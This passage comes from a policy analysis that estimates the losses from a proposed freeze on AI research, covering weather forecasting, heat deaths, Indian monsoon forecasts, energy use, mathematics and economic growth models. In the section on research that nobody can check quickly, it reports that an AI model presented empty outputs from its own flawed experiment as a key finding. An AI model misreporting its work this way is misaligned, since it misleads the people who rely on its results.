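The accuracy figures warrant more caution. Google's newest model, WeatherNext 3, updates every hour and maps temperature on a 5 km grid. *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (Google, 2026) reports that its rain forecasts score up to 60 percent better against a NASA satellite dataset, but only 10 percent better against rain gauges. Google trained the model on the NASA data, so the gauges are probably the fairer test. *RealBench* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) adds that most benchmarks use reconstructions like ERA5, which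 forecasters do not have in time for a real forecast.

Learned forecasts have a mixed record on extreme weather. In April 2025 Storm Hans dropped up to 446 mm of rain in a day on the southern Alps. ECMWF's learned and physics-based ensembles both gave early warning but predicted too little rain, and the learned ensemble was further off. Two weeks later, the learned ensemble predicted the temperatures of a French heatwave more accurately than the physics-based one. NOAA gets its best results by combining learned and physics-based forecasts in one ensemble, which is a good reason to expect progress from both.

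For tropical cyclones, the gain is larger. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) reports that its three-day forecasts of a storm's path and strength are as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, an improvement that used to take about a decade. The company has released the model for anyone to use, so a freeze would not undo this gain, but it could delay the next one. Cyclones have killed more than 700,000 people in fifty years, or 14,000 a year. If another day of warning would prevent a tenth of those deaths, a twenty-year delay would result in 28,000 more deaths.

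### Climate projection is a harder problem

A weather forecast starts from a measured state of the atmosphere and runs for a couple of weeks. An eighty-year climate projection needs about 117,000 six-hour steps, so a tiny error in each can build up. The projection also has to describe a climate warmer than any in the training data.

Learned weather models can handle some conditions that differ from their training data. Rackow, Koldunov and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of AI-based weather forecasts in a changing climate*, started several models from simulated states of a world 2.9°C warmer and found that their short forecasts remained skilful. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, removed every strong cyclone from a model's training data, and the model then failed to forecast the strongest ones. When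 they removed strong cyclones from only one ocean basin, the model could apply what it had learned from the other basins. Learned models can apparently forecast familiar kinds of events in new places, but have trouble with events stronger than any in their training data.

NeuralGCM, a Google model, is designed to get around this by combining the two approaches. It uses physics equations for the large-scale movement of air and a neural network for processes too small for the grid, such as clouds. Given the sea temperatures, it tracked several decades of past climate well. Its developers acknowledged in 2024 that it did not extrapolate to substantially different future climates.

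Another option is to train on physics simulations of warmer worlds. Clark, Watt-Meyer and colleagues (2024), in *ACE2-SOM*, trained a model on simulations at several carbon dioxide levels and tested it at a level they had held back. It accurately reproduced the settled climate at that level, but when they suddenly quadrupled carbon dioxide, it warmed far too fast and violated conservation of energy. Such a model is useful for producing many copies of a simulation with little computing, but it also reproduces the simulation's errors in clouds or oceans. The baseline should therefore include climate projections that need less computing, while any large gain in their accuracy is still speculative.

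### Deaths avoided by better temperature forecasts

People who expect a hot day can stay indoors or check on an elderly neighbour. To estimate how many lives this saves, *Fatal Errors* (Shrader, Bakkensen and Lemoine, 2023) matched American death records from 2005 to 2017 with official temperature forecasts issued the day before. It compared days with the same actual temperature but different forecasts, so the difference in deaths should reflect the forecast rather than the weather.

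Deaths rose when the forecast was too mild and did not fall when it was too extreme. Errors in the two directions therefore don't cancel out, and halving the typical error would save about 2,200 American lives a year (95 percent confidence interval roughly 1,000 to 3,500). Most of the benefit would come on ordinary warm and cool days, because very hot days are rare.

The money value depends heavily on the method. At $9.5 million per life, the lives saved are worth $21 billion a year, but Shrader and colleagues put people's willingness to pay for the improvement at only $2.1 billion. The lower figure subtracts the cost of precautions such as staying at home or running the air conditioning.

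Suppose AI would cut the typical error by 10 percent in year 5, and a freeze postpones that until year 25. In the study's model, the deaths that errors cause rise with the square of the error. Halving the error would prevent 1 − 0.5² = 75 percent of these deaths, which implies a total of about 2,990 a year. A 10 percent cut would prevent 1 − 0.9² = 19 percent, or about 570 a year, so a twenty-year delay would lead to about 11,400 additional American deaths. At a 3 percent discount rate, the loss has a present value of about $69 billion using the value of a statistical life, or $6.9 billion using willingness to pay. If AI progressed at three times the normal speed after the freeze, the improvement would arrive in year 22, and the delay would cause about 9,500 deaths instead.

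The world has about 26 times as many people as the United States had during the study, so scaling by population would bring the loss to 300,000 lives. This estimate is crude. Many people elsewhere lack air conditioning or never see a forecast, which would lower the figure, but many also face worse heat and have worse forecasts, which would raise it. The study also covers only temperature forecasts one day ahead, while most of the measured gains from AI are in forecasts several days ahead.

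The same arithmetic gives a rough ceiling on the loss. A twenty-year delay in providing everyone with perfect day-ahead temperature forecasts would lead to about 1.6 million deaths. The middle view of medicine gave 65 million deaths in the spillover case, so even a large error in the weather estimate would hardly change the total.

### The monsoon forecasts of 2025

In India, AI forecasts have already reached people who had no useful forecast before. Farmers who sow at the first rain can lose the crop if a dry spell follows, but public forecasts gave them either one date for the whole country or a few days' notice. In 2025 the Indian government texted 38 million farmers in 13 states weekly AI forecasts of the probability that lasting rain would start locally in each of the coming weeks.

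*Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which combines AIFS, NeuralGCM and a century of rainfall records. The researchers compared its forecasts with what a farmer would already expect. In one region, past onset dates alone give a 9 percent chance that the rains will start in the week after 26 June, but a farmer who can see that they haven't started yet should put the chance at 42 percent. At longer lead times, the AI models alone did not reliably beat this reasoning, but the combined system did, by about 15 percent one week ahead and by less out to four weeks. It also predicted that year's unusual pause in the rains.

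The evidence on benefits is weaker. AgriTimes' *Government pilots AI based local monsoon forecasting to aid Kharif sowing* reports that between 31 and 52 percent of farmers in telephone surveys in two states had changed their planting decisions. Such surveys have no control group, and people may overstate how much they used a free service. *The value of forecasts* (Burlig, Jina and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence from a trial of a different monsoon forecast, which randomly assigned 250 villages to receive a forecast, insurance or neither. Farmers whose forecast was worse than they expected planted less land and spent less on some supplies.

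Aitken and colleagues argue that forecasts should be judged by whether they change farmers' decisions, because one season's harvest cannot show whether a forecast helped. A farmer who buys drought-resistant seed may harvest less in a wet year and still have been wise to buy it. Changed decisions show that a forecast has value, but not how much. If 40 percent of the 38 million farmers acted on the forecast and each gained an illustrative $10 a season, the benefit would be $152 million a year.

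This programme would keep running under a freeze because its models already exist, but the freeze would affect the next version and its spread to other countries. According to Masiwal and colleagues, forecasts for tomorrow in some poor countries are less accurate than forecasts for next week in rich ones, and models that run without a supercomputer could help close that gap. In the team's tests, no model was clearly best, and ECMWF's physics model did about as well as the learned ones. GenCast also did well, but the team left it out of the Indian system because running it over enough past years to check it would have taken too much computing.

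### What better climate knowledge is worth

The largest estimate in this field comes from a 2015 study by Chris Hope of Cambridge, which valued better knowledge of the transient climate response at $10 trillion (Cambridge Judge Business School, *The value of climate change research*, 2015). The transient climate response is the amount of warming by the time carbon dioxide has doubled, if it rises by 1 percent a year.

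Hope used PAGE09, a model that links emissions to warming, economic damage and the cost of cutting emissions. He found the best path for emissions under present uncertainty, then the best path if scientists had roughly halved it, and took the difference in expected costs. The knowledge was worth $10.3 trillion if it arrived in time to adjust emissions in 2020, and $9.7 trillion if it arrived by 2030.

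The gap between those two figures matters more for a freeze than either figure does, because it measures the cost of delay. Ten years of delay cost $0.6 trillion, so at the same rate twenty years would cost about $1.2 trillion. AI would account for only part of the improvement. If it contributed a tenth, the loss from a twenty-year freeze would be about $120 billion.

Even that may be too high. Hope assumes that governments respond to new knowledge by choosing the best possible policy, which they have seldom done. He also assumes that the knowledge arrives all at once, whereas *The value of knowledge accumulation on climate sensitivity uncertainty* finds that when people learn gradually, the benefits become apparent only in the second half of the century. Much of the learning will also come from measurement. Cooke et al. (2015) value a more accurate satellite system because it would reveal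 the true rate of warming sooner, and a freeze would not prevent its launch.

### How much of this a freeze would take

In the narrow case the loss is small, because most weather models are small enough to need no approval, and weather services could retrain and improve them as before. The services would miss out on faster chips and on any help future general-purpose AI would have given meteorologists with writing code or finding errors in their data.

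Suppose those account for a tenth of the gain in the temperature example. The spillover case here uses 0.25 for s.

| Case | Share of the gain lost | American lives | Lives worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 10 percent | 1,100 | 30,000 |
| Spillover | 33 percent | 3,700 | 98,000 |
| Broad | 100 percent | 11,400 | 300,000 |

Finer grids could increase the loss. A grid five times finer has 25 times as many points, and if training compute grew in proportion, a model like GenCast would need up to 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, well into the range that requires approval. As with Evo 2's architecture, officials could also treat ECMWF's method of producing ensembles with less compute as banned efficiency research. Google and Microsoft, which built several of the best models, might close their weather teams if a freeze shrank the rest of their AI research. ECMWF and NOAA are public bodies and would almost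 certainly continue their work.

### Energy use under a freeze

A freeze would keep the energy used per AI task near today's level. Google reported in August 2025 that a typical text prompt to its Gemini chatbot used 0.24 watt-hours, 33 times less than a year earlier. Without a freeze, such savings would presumably continue for a while, but more slowly.

Using less energy per prompt does not necessarily reduce total use, because people use AI more as it gets cheaper. The International Energy Agency estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that data centres used 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity, and expected them to use 945 by 2030. Simple chatbot prompts account for little of this. A billion people sending ten prompts a day would use about 0.9 terawatt-hours a year at Google's figure for energy per prompt. Training, video, long tasks by AI agents and ordinary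 computing use far more.

Suppose energy per task would fall by a factor f without a freeze, and the price would fall with it. If the number of tasks then grows by f^η, where η measures how strongly people respond to lower prices, total energy use changes by

f^(η − 1).

If energy per task falls tenfold and η is 0.5, total energy use drops by about two-thirds, so the freeze wastes energy. If η is 1.5, total use roughly triples, so the freeze saves energy. Nobody has a reliable estimate of η for AI, but data-centre demand has kept rising while the energy per prompt fell, which suggests the higher value, although new users and new products explain some of the rise. The treaty draft's limits on training runs and chip supply would also hold energy use down, so the total would very likely be lower under the freeze.

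If the freeze prevented half of the growth the IEA expects by 2030, it would save 265 terawatt-hours a year. At the current world average of about 0.44 kg of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, that would avoid 117 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or 0.3 percent of emissions from energy. At $190 a tonne, the figure the US Environmental Protection Agency adopted in 2023, the benefit would be about $22 billion a year. The 15,000 lives a year in the worldwide temperature example are worth about $3 billion at the $20,000 per life-year used for medicine, so the benefit of lower emissions could outweigh the loss of better temperature forecasts.

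AI can also reduce emissions, for example by helping to run power grids and factories more efficiently. The IEA estimated that wide adoption of such applications could cut energy emissions by around 5 percent in 2035, which is much more than data centres emit. But that estimate covers existing applications, which people could keep adopting under a freeze.

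## Scientific discovery and economic growth: estimating the loss

Analysts can name the benefits in medicine and weather forecasting in advance, such as a postponed death or an extra day of warning. But much of the gain from research comes from discoveries nobody can predict, so economists estimate it through its effect on growth. The growth lost to a freeze could be small, or it could exceed all the other losses combined, depending mostly on how much of scientists' work AI could take over.

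### Mathematics in 2026

AI has changed mathematics faster than any other science. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), Damon Binder, an AI risk researcher who writes as djbinder, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. AI systems and mathematicians resolved 32 of the top 100 in six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. The best known is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved it in November 2026 with the company's internal Claude models.

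*Mathematical Proofs by AI* (Techno | Phil | oSoph, 2026) reports that AI had a part in 88 of the 95 top-300 problems resolved in 2026, and estimates that six months of progress equalled about 25 years of ordinary research, a fiftyfold speed-up. In October, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, 63 percent of which it had fully solved. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the computing cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000 per result.

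None of this has much economic value yet. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) says he knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results. One is a faster algorithm for the Fourier transform, which phones and medical scanners compute constantly, but the improvement is far too small for anyone to adopt the new algorithm. Aaronson has no doubt, however, that people who understood the ideas in all 372 papers would find practical uses for some of them. The history of mathematics supports this, although such uses have often taken a long time to appear.

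Under a freeze, mathematicians would lose only the solutions that better models could have found. OpenAI's system tried about 4,000 problems and got results on 9 percent, so many remain for better models to try. In *mathematics and compounding*, Davies (2026) suspects that AI may soon use up the problems mathematicians currently find interesting, after which progress would slow to the rate at which humans think of new ones. If so, a freeze would set mathematics back less than the results of 2026 suggest.

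### Evidence from the laboratory sciences

In the natural sciences, the evidence that AI helps is better for output than for quality or breadth. Hao, Xu, Li and Evans (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, examined 41 million papers and found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. But the range of topics in AI-assisted research was about 5 percent narrower, probably because researchers move toward questions with plenty of existing data. The productivity figures probably overstate AI's effect, since ambitious and well-funded scientists are more likely to adopt new tools.

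AlphaFold may be an exception to the narrowing of research. The Innovation Growth Lab, a research group that evaluates innovation policy, found that structural biologists using AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40 percent more new experimental protein structures, and that these tended to be less like known ones. Here too, the scientists who adopted the tool may have differed from those who didn't.

Turning predictions into discoveries has been harder in materials science. In 2023 Google DeepMind's GNoME system predicted 2.2 million new crystals, about 380,000 of them stable enough to be promising. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined a sample and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), a widely shared paper, reported that AI helped a company's scientists discover 44 percent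 more materials. MIT, where its author was a student, announced in 2025 that it had no confidence in the data, so the figure is not a reliable basis for estimating the cost of a freeze.

Software security is a useful comparison because its databases record how serious each vulnerability is. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found that vulnerability reports had sped up, but less so in the more severe categories. The number of flaws that attackers exploit had grown more slowly still. If science follows the same pattern, counting papers or predicted crystals will overstate what AI adds.

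### Research that nobody can check quickly

A computer can check a proof, which gives an AI system a clear training signal, but most research has no such test. Epoch AI gave models tasks from its own staff's work, such as planning experiments and writing short articles, and graded the results as it would grade an employee's. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of the six models in the November round met the standard on any task. The best, Claude Fable 5.2, averaged 82 percent. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they had trouble identifying the important findings.

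An error from the October round shows why high-scoring work can still fail. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but allowed them so little text that 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models' abilities. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, note that a person still has to find and fix every mistake like this. They also dropped the task of making basic charts because a model could now usually do it in one try, and Epoch has partly automated that step in its own work.

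In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their own test, expert reviewers clearly rejected the research papers that AI agents wrote.

Simple arithmetic shows how much the unautomated part matters. If AI does a share v of research work instantly and the rest takes as long as before, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

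1 / (1 − v).

If AI can do half the work of research (v = 0.5), research goes at most twice as fast, however capable the AI is. A tenfold speed-up requires AI to do at least 90 percent of the work. A chemist who spends half the week running reactions can't get a fiftyfold speed-up from better reasoning, though robots might eventually raise v by doing some of the laboratory work.

### AI as a cheaper way to do existing work

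Economists have two main ways to turn these abilities into growth. The more cautious one treats AI as a tool that cuts the cost of tasks people already do. Daron Acemoglu of MIT set it out in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), and Arnon (2025), in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, applied it with different inputs for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania. The equation is

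rise in productivity = e × p × c × l,

where e is the share of the economy whose tasks AI could do, p the share of those tasks worth automating, c the saving in labour costs and l labour's share of the income from those tasks. Productivity here means output from a given amount of labour and capital. Multiplying by the share of businesses that have adopted AI so far gives the effect at any date.

| Input | Acemoglu | Arnon, current tools | Arnon, long run |
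|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed share of the economy (e) | 20 percent | 40 percent | |
| Share worth automating (p) | 23 percent | 23 percent | |
| Share of the economy affected (e × p) | 4.6 percent | 9.2 percent | 15 percent |
| Saving in labour costs (c) | 27 percent | 25 percent | 40 percent |
| Labour's share (l) | 55 percent | 55 percent | 55 percent |
| Rise in productivity | 0.7 percent | 1.3 percent | 3.3 percent |

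The 55 percent is a round number that roughly reproduces the published results. Arnon projects a rise of 1.5 percent by 2035 and 3.7 percent by 2075, with AI adding at most 0.2 percentage points to growth in any one year.

Arnon's exposed share is double Acemoglu's because they interpret the same data differently. An earlier study had grouped tasks by how much of each one AI could do and given each group a score. Acemoglu took a score of 0.5 to mean that AI could do half of the task, and he left that group out. According to Arnon, the score meant that AI could do anywhere from 50 to 90 percent of the task, so he included the group.

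The estimates of cost savings come from experiments with tools that existed by 2025. In customer service, for example, an AI assistant helped workers complete 14 percent more tasks. Better models would presumably save more, so Arnon raises the estimated saving to 40 percent over the coming decades.

Other estimates are somewhat higher. A table in Apollo Academy's *Academic studies inconclusive about the impact of AI on productivity* (2026) gives gains of 0.07 to 0.6 percentage points a year. Third Way's *How will AI impact the federal budget* puts American output 1.9 percent higher by 2035. Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026) describes a more optimistic scenario in which productivity grows 2.5 percent a year for five years, up from 1.8 percent over the last decade.

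A freeze would forfeit only part of these gains, because businesses would keep adopting existing AI. With the saving in labour costs in Arnon's long-run column held at 25 percent, productivity would rise by 2.1 percent if the affected share of the economy still grew to 15 percent, and by 1.3 percent if that share stayed at 9.2 percent. Long-run output would therefore be 1.2 to 2 percent lower than without a freeze.

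The method always gives a one-off gain, because a business can only automate a given task once. Davies points out that if AI replaced all lawyers by 2030, it could not replace them again in 2031. Even if AI did the affected 15 percent of the economy's work for nothing, costs would fall by 15 percent and the same resources would produce about 18 percent more.

Arnon acknowledges that his estimate leaves out new products and any effect of AI on innovation. That is a serious omission for a ban on research, because most economists think innovation is the main source of long-run growth. Research and development makes up about 3.5 percent of American output, so by his method, making all of it free would add less than 4 percent to output.

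### AI as a source of new ideas

The second method starts from the production of ideas. Once someone has discovered a better battery or a better algorithm, every factory can use it at the same time, and the discovery does not wear out. Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, used the equation

growth rate of A = α × S × A^(−β),

where A is the productivity that comes from accumulated ideas, S is research effort, α is a constant and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. For the American economy as a whole, they estimated β at about 3.1. Research effort has grown by roughly 4 percent a year, and in the long run growth from new ideas settles at 4 / 3.1, or about 1.3 percent a year.

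Suppose AI doubles research effort once and for all. Growth from new ideas doubles at first, to 2.6 percent a year, then slowly returns to 1.3 percent as the easier discoveries run out. More generally, if AI multiplies research effort by m from the start, productivity after t years exceeds its baseline by a factor of

[(1 + m × (e^(nt) − 1)) / e^(nt)]^(1/β),

where n is the normal growth of research effort and e is the base of natural logarithms. With m at 2, productivity is 15 percent higher after twenty years and eventually 25 percent higher. With m at 10, which is what compressing a century of progress into a decade would require, it is 78 percent higher after twenty years and eventually more than double.

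So a single increase in research effort raises economic growth only temporarily, although the effect can last decades. For growth to stay higher, research effort has to keep growing at a faster rate. The number of human researchers cannot do that for long, because the supply of people is limited. The number of AI researchers might, since more chips and better algorithms would keep adding to it. Each extra percentage point in the yearly growth of research effort eventually adds about a third of a point to economic growth. Economists call such models semi-endogenous, because growth comes from research inside the model but lasts only as long as research effort keeps expanding.

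Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) builds this idea into a simulation of the whole economy. Investment pays for chips and for research on hardware and software, which together produce effective compute. Effective compute determines how many tasks AI can automate and how many digital workers are available to do them. Automation raises output, and part of the extra output is reinvested in AI. Under some user settings, this loop makes growth accelerate, so the results can far exceed those of the task-based method.

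A freeze would break the loop at the research stage. Investment could then buy only more chips of the existing kind, and the treaty draft limits those too. GATE is therefore well suited to showing how a freeze would slow growth, but it has gaps. It leaves out productivity growth from anything other than AI, so it can't show what AI would do for battery research or plant breeding. It also represents algorithmic progress as a single number, which assumes that the gains are the same at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments with transformers call that assumption into question.

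The two methods differ so much because one estimates AI's effect on ordinary work and the other its effect on research. Acemoglu gets 0.7 percent by assuming slightly cheaper work in a twentieth of the economy. A tenfold rise in research effort gives 78 percent after twenty years, over a hundred times as much, because every discovery benefits the whole economy and adds to earlier ones. Choosing between them means judging how much of research AI will be able to do and how soon anyone will use the results.

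Kapoor and colleagues give a reason to expect less growth than the idea-production equation implies. They expect AI to keep improving quickly but think that people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. A discovery has to pass through regulators, investors and managers before it raises output, and they don't speed up in proportion when discoveries come sooner. Kapoor and colleagues think these obstacles can change, and want to reform the institutions. They also observe that some of the AI industry's strongest critics share its belief that sufficiently capable AI will overcome such obstacles. A supporter of the freeze who holds that belief should accept a high estimate of lost growth, assuming the AI would have been safe.

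### What a dollar of lost research is worth

Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers offer a way to check these figures without modelling AI. In *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (2020), they imagine a country that stops all research for one year. It saves the money it would have spent, but its output is permanently lower by one year's growth. The ratio of benefit to cost is

(g / r) / x,

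where g is yearly growth per person, r is the discount rate and x is research spending as a share of output. For the United States, with growth at 1.8 percent, a discount rate of 5 percent and research spending at 2.7 percent of output (a long-run figure, lower than today's), the lost growth is worth 36 percent of a year's output. Dividing by 2.7 percent gives a return of about $13 for each dollar.

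Jones and Summers then adjust for the years new ideas take to spread and the new equipment they often need, both of which lower the return. Even on cautious assumptions, they find it hard to get an average return below $4. Including health benefits and gains to other countries can raise it above $20. Using a discount rate of 3 percent raises the result of the basic calculation from $13 to $22.

The world spends about $3 trillion a year on research and development. Suppose a freeze deprived science of AI assistance equivalent to 11 percent of that, or $330 billion a year. If each dollar of research produces $4 in social benefits, society would lose $1.3 trillion for each year of the freeze. At $13 in benefits per dollar, it would lose $4.4 trillion. Over twenty years, the present value of these losses, at a 3 percent discount rate, is between $20 trillion and $65 trillion.

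This is an average return, and the last dollar a country spends probably earns less than the average. The calculation also assumes that nobody ever makes up the lost research. If science caught up quickly after the freeze, the loss would be smaller. The figures also don't subtract what it would have cost to provide the AI assistance.

### The present value of slower growth

This direct estimate of the cost of slower growth assumes that world output starts at $120 trillion a year and, without a freeze, grows at 3 percent after inflation. A freeze lowers that growth rate by a fixed amount for twenty years. The resulting gap in output then closes evenly over ten years, as it would if AI progressed at three times its normal speed. Losses are in trillions of dollars.

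| Growth lost each year | Output gap in year 20 | Freeze years only, 3 percent discount rate | Including recovery, 3 percent | Including recovery, 7 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 1.9 percent | 24 | 35 | 19 |
| 0.5 points | 9.3 percent | 119 | 169 | 92 |
| 2 points | 32 percent | 434 | 609 | 336 |

Lowering annual growth by a tenth of a percentage point for twenty years adds up to a loss of $24 trillion, a fifth of a year's world output. If output never recovered, each further decade would add $23 trillion in the first row and $389 trillion in the last. At a discount rate equal to the growth rate, the total would have no limit, so an analyst who assumes a permanent loss should say how many years the estimate covers.

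### Choosing a growth figure

The idea-production equation shows how much AI would have to contribute for each row to be right. The next table gives the extra research effort that would produce the same gap by year 20, and the share of research work AI would have to take over, calculated from the earlier formula for v. Both figures are relative to what existing systems could do under a freeze.

| Growth lost each year | Research effort with better AI | Share of research work AI takes over |
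|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 1.11 times | 10 percent |
| 0.5 points | 1.6 times | 39 percent |
| 2 points | 5.3 times | 81 percent |

For anyone who expects institutions to determine the pace, the 0.1-point figure suits the narrow case. It is close to the task-based method's estimated loss of 1.2 to 2 percent of output, and AI would need to do very little in the laboratory to produce it. Half a point is reasonable for the spillover case, in which applied science also loses about a third of its progress. Given what AI did in mathematics within one year, it would be surprising if it could not take over 39 percent of research work at some point in twenty. But it would have to do so early in the freeze to produce a gap of this size.

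The figure of two points applies to the broad case and to readers who expect AI to automate most of science. As in medicine, someone who shares Amodei's view should use a figure near the top of the range even in the narrow case. The $609 trillion figure depends on such a capable system being safe.

Half a point seems somewhat high to me as a central estimate if the baseline includes the slowdown in efficiency gains discussed earlier, and a tenth of a point seems low after the events of 2026. A range of 0.1 to 0.5 points, or $35 trillion to $169 trillion including recovery, covers most of the possibilities between Acemoglu's view and a strong but uneven effect on science.

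### Counting medical gains once

Growth figures and medical figures overlap, so adding them can count some benefits twice. Output statistics include sales of new drugs and the work of people who would otherwise have been ill, but they leave out most of what a longer life is worth to the person living it. The money value placed on the lives lost to a freeze, $13 trillion in the middle view of medicine, is therefore largely separate from lost output.

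The risk of double counting is greatest with Jones and Summers's higher return estimates, which already include better health. Adding the medical estimate to a return of $20 per dollar of research would count the same longer lives twice. Using the $4 or $13 figure avoids most of the problem. An analyst could also remove medical research from the growth estimate. If a fifth of the 0.5-point loss came from medicine, for example, the remaining loss would be 0.4 points.

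### Who would bear the loss

In rich countries, the direct loss would fall mainly on the owners and customers of businesses that employ many office workers. Arnon estimates that AI could do 75.5 percent of the work in office and administrative jobs but only 8.9 percent in construction and mining. Some of those office workers would gain from a freeze because they would keep jobs or wages they would have lost to better AI, a transfer that a figure for world output doesn't show.

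Poorer countries have fewer such jobs, so the task-based method gives a smaller estimate of their loss. But they have more to gain from cheap substitutes for the doctors, teachers and engineers they can't afford to train. Suppose a medical consultation with a strong model costs 20 cents in computing, and a rural health service can pay only 2 cents. If the price fell by two-thirds each year, the service could afford it in about two years. Under a freeze, it would have to use weaker models or wait for developers to cut costs further with known methods.

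Models that anyone can download would reduce the loss. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the best of them match the cybersecurity scores that the leading closed models reached six or seven months earlier. But a freeze would prevent the next, cheaper generation from arriving.

Slower growth also hurts more at a low income. If a country's income is $2,000 per person and grows at 4 percent a year, it reaches about $4,380 after twenty years. If a freeze cuts growth by half a percentage point, it reaches about $3,980. The $400 difference is tiny in a world total, but for a family at that income it could pay for school fees or a course of medicine. Economists often assume that the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to income. Under that assumption, losing $400 at an income of about $4,000 does as much harm as losing $6,000 at an income of $60,000.

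## Preprints, publication and reproducibility: estimating the damage to open science

The estimates so far assume that scientists under a freeze could read, copy and check each other's permitted work as freely as they do now. The MIRI draft would make that harder, because it restricts publishing and teaching as well as research. The extra loss is probably a few percent of applied progress, and small research groups would bear most of it.

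### How machine learning researchers share results

Machine learning researchers usually announce a result by posting a preprint, a paper that peer reviewers have not yet checked, on a free server such as arXiv. Many also release their code, and some release the model's weights (its parameters) so that anyone can run it. Other groups can then test a new method within days. The transformer spread through an openly published paper, and *If Anyone Builds It* credits that paper with starting the boom in language models. Supporters of a freeze therefore see open publication as one of the main ways the danger spreads.

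This system was already under strain in 2026. Monthly submissions to arXiv, which also covers physics and mathematics, took eight years to double, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then almost doubled again in two years, to 40,363 (Boboris, 2026, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*). The September 2026 papers generated nearly 9,000 support tickets for staff and volunteer moderators. On 1 October arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers a month, as a stopgap while it improves its moderation. It still received about 42,000 papers that month (Times Higher Education, 2026, *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*). In a blog post, Avasthi (2026) objects that under the limit, the volunteers' spare time determines how much science enters the record.

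The leading companies share much less than universities do. Scher and colleagues tried to count the researchers at top AI companies using the author lists of the companies' technical papers. That worked for DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, but Anthropic and xAI had not published enough detail. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, design and training compute.

The baseline has to include this secrecy. If companies would have kept half of all useful new methods secret for years anyway, a ban on publication deprives outside researchers of only the other half.

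### One paper's route through the rules

Paragraph 4 of Article VIII bars states from publishing, teaching, funding or hosting banned research. It is this broad because people could otherwise split a project between countries. Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one country that hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third. The paragraph does not forbid publishing controlled research, but the Research Controls division could review it.

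Article IX would add an agency in each country to stay in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, set penalties, and run a secure system for reporting and containing accidental discoveries. American and Chinese officials could interview those researchers and place auditors in organisations whose projects are hard to tell apart from restricted research.

Suppose a university group in Lisbon finds a way to compute attention that halves the cost of training protein models on long proteins. It wants to publish the method, the code and a new model that predicts which mutations cause disease.

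The group must first find out whether its work is legal. The medical purpose favours an exemption, but chatbot developers could probably adapt the code. A halving might not be "dramatic" enough for Article VIII to restrict it, but the draft's commentary would restrict it. The group asks its national agency, which passes the question to the division. Article VIII lets researchers request a ruling but sets no deadline for an answer.

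While they wait, the researchers don't know whether they may send the code to a co-author in Brazil, teach it to master's students or describe it at a conference. If the division later decides that the method is banned, each could turn out to have been an offence, so a cautious university lawyer would advise against all of them.

If the division exempts the work, the group has lost only time. If it classifies the work as controlled, the group can continue under monitoring. If it bans the method, the group has to stop, and could at most publish the predictions about mutations without explaining how the model made them, which would make them hard for other scientists to check. The division can also reclassify methods later, so a method that was legal in year 3 might be banned in year 6, after other groups have built on it.

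Posting the paper might cause a further delay. If "hosting" includes websites, a preprint server's operators would probably require proof of a ruling before accepting anything about training methods. Suppose 5 percent of 40,000 monthly papers needed a ruling, and each ruling took a reviewer two working days. The division would need about 200 full-time reviewers who understood machine learning well, and could hire some of them from among the researchers the freeze had put out of work.

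*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) describes a similar system that the American patent office ran during the Second World War. Patent examiners sent sensitive applications to officials from four agencies. Any one agency could have an invention kept secret, but all four had to agree to lift the order, which could take two to six months. An official at the time noted a "natural tendency" to "play it safe". Reviewers under a freeze would have the same incentive, since people would blame them for releasing a dangerous method but would seldom notice a useful one they had held back.

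### What happens when researchers lose access

Four historical episodes give a sense of how much later research disappears when scientists cannot freely use earlier results.

The First World War cut off German and Austrian scientists from those in Britain, France and eventually the United States, and an Allied boycott prolonged the split after 1918. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) tracks 8,734 university scientists from 1905 to 1930. The share of citations that went to recent research from the enemy camp fell by about 85 percent. Citations to the enemy's pre-war research did not fall in the same way, which suggests that scientists had not seen the new papers, rather than refusing to cite them.

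The team measured the effect on output by comparing fields that had depended on enemy research with fields that had not. Before the war, 32 percent of American biochemists' citations to leading research were to work from enemy countries, mainly Germany, compared with 6 percent for American biologists. After 1914 the biochemists' output fell by 33 percent relative to the biologists'. Italian physicists had depended on enemy research more than almost anyone, and their output fell by 55 percent relative to a field that had relied only on leading work from home. Fields that had depended on enemy research had still not recovered by 1930.

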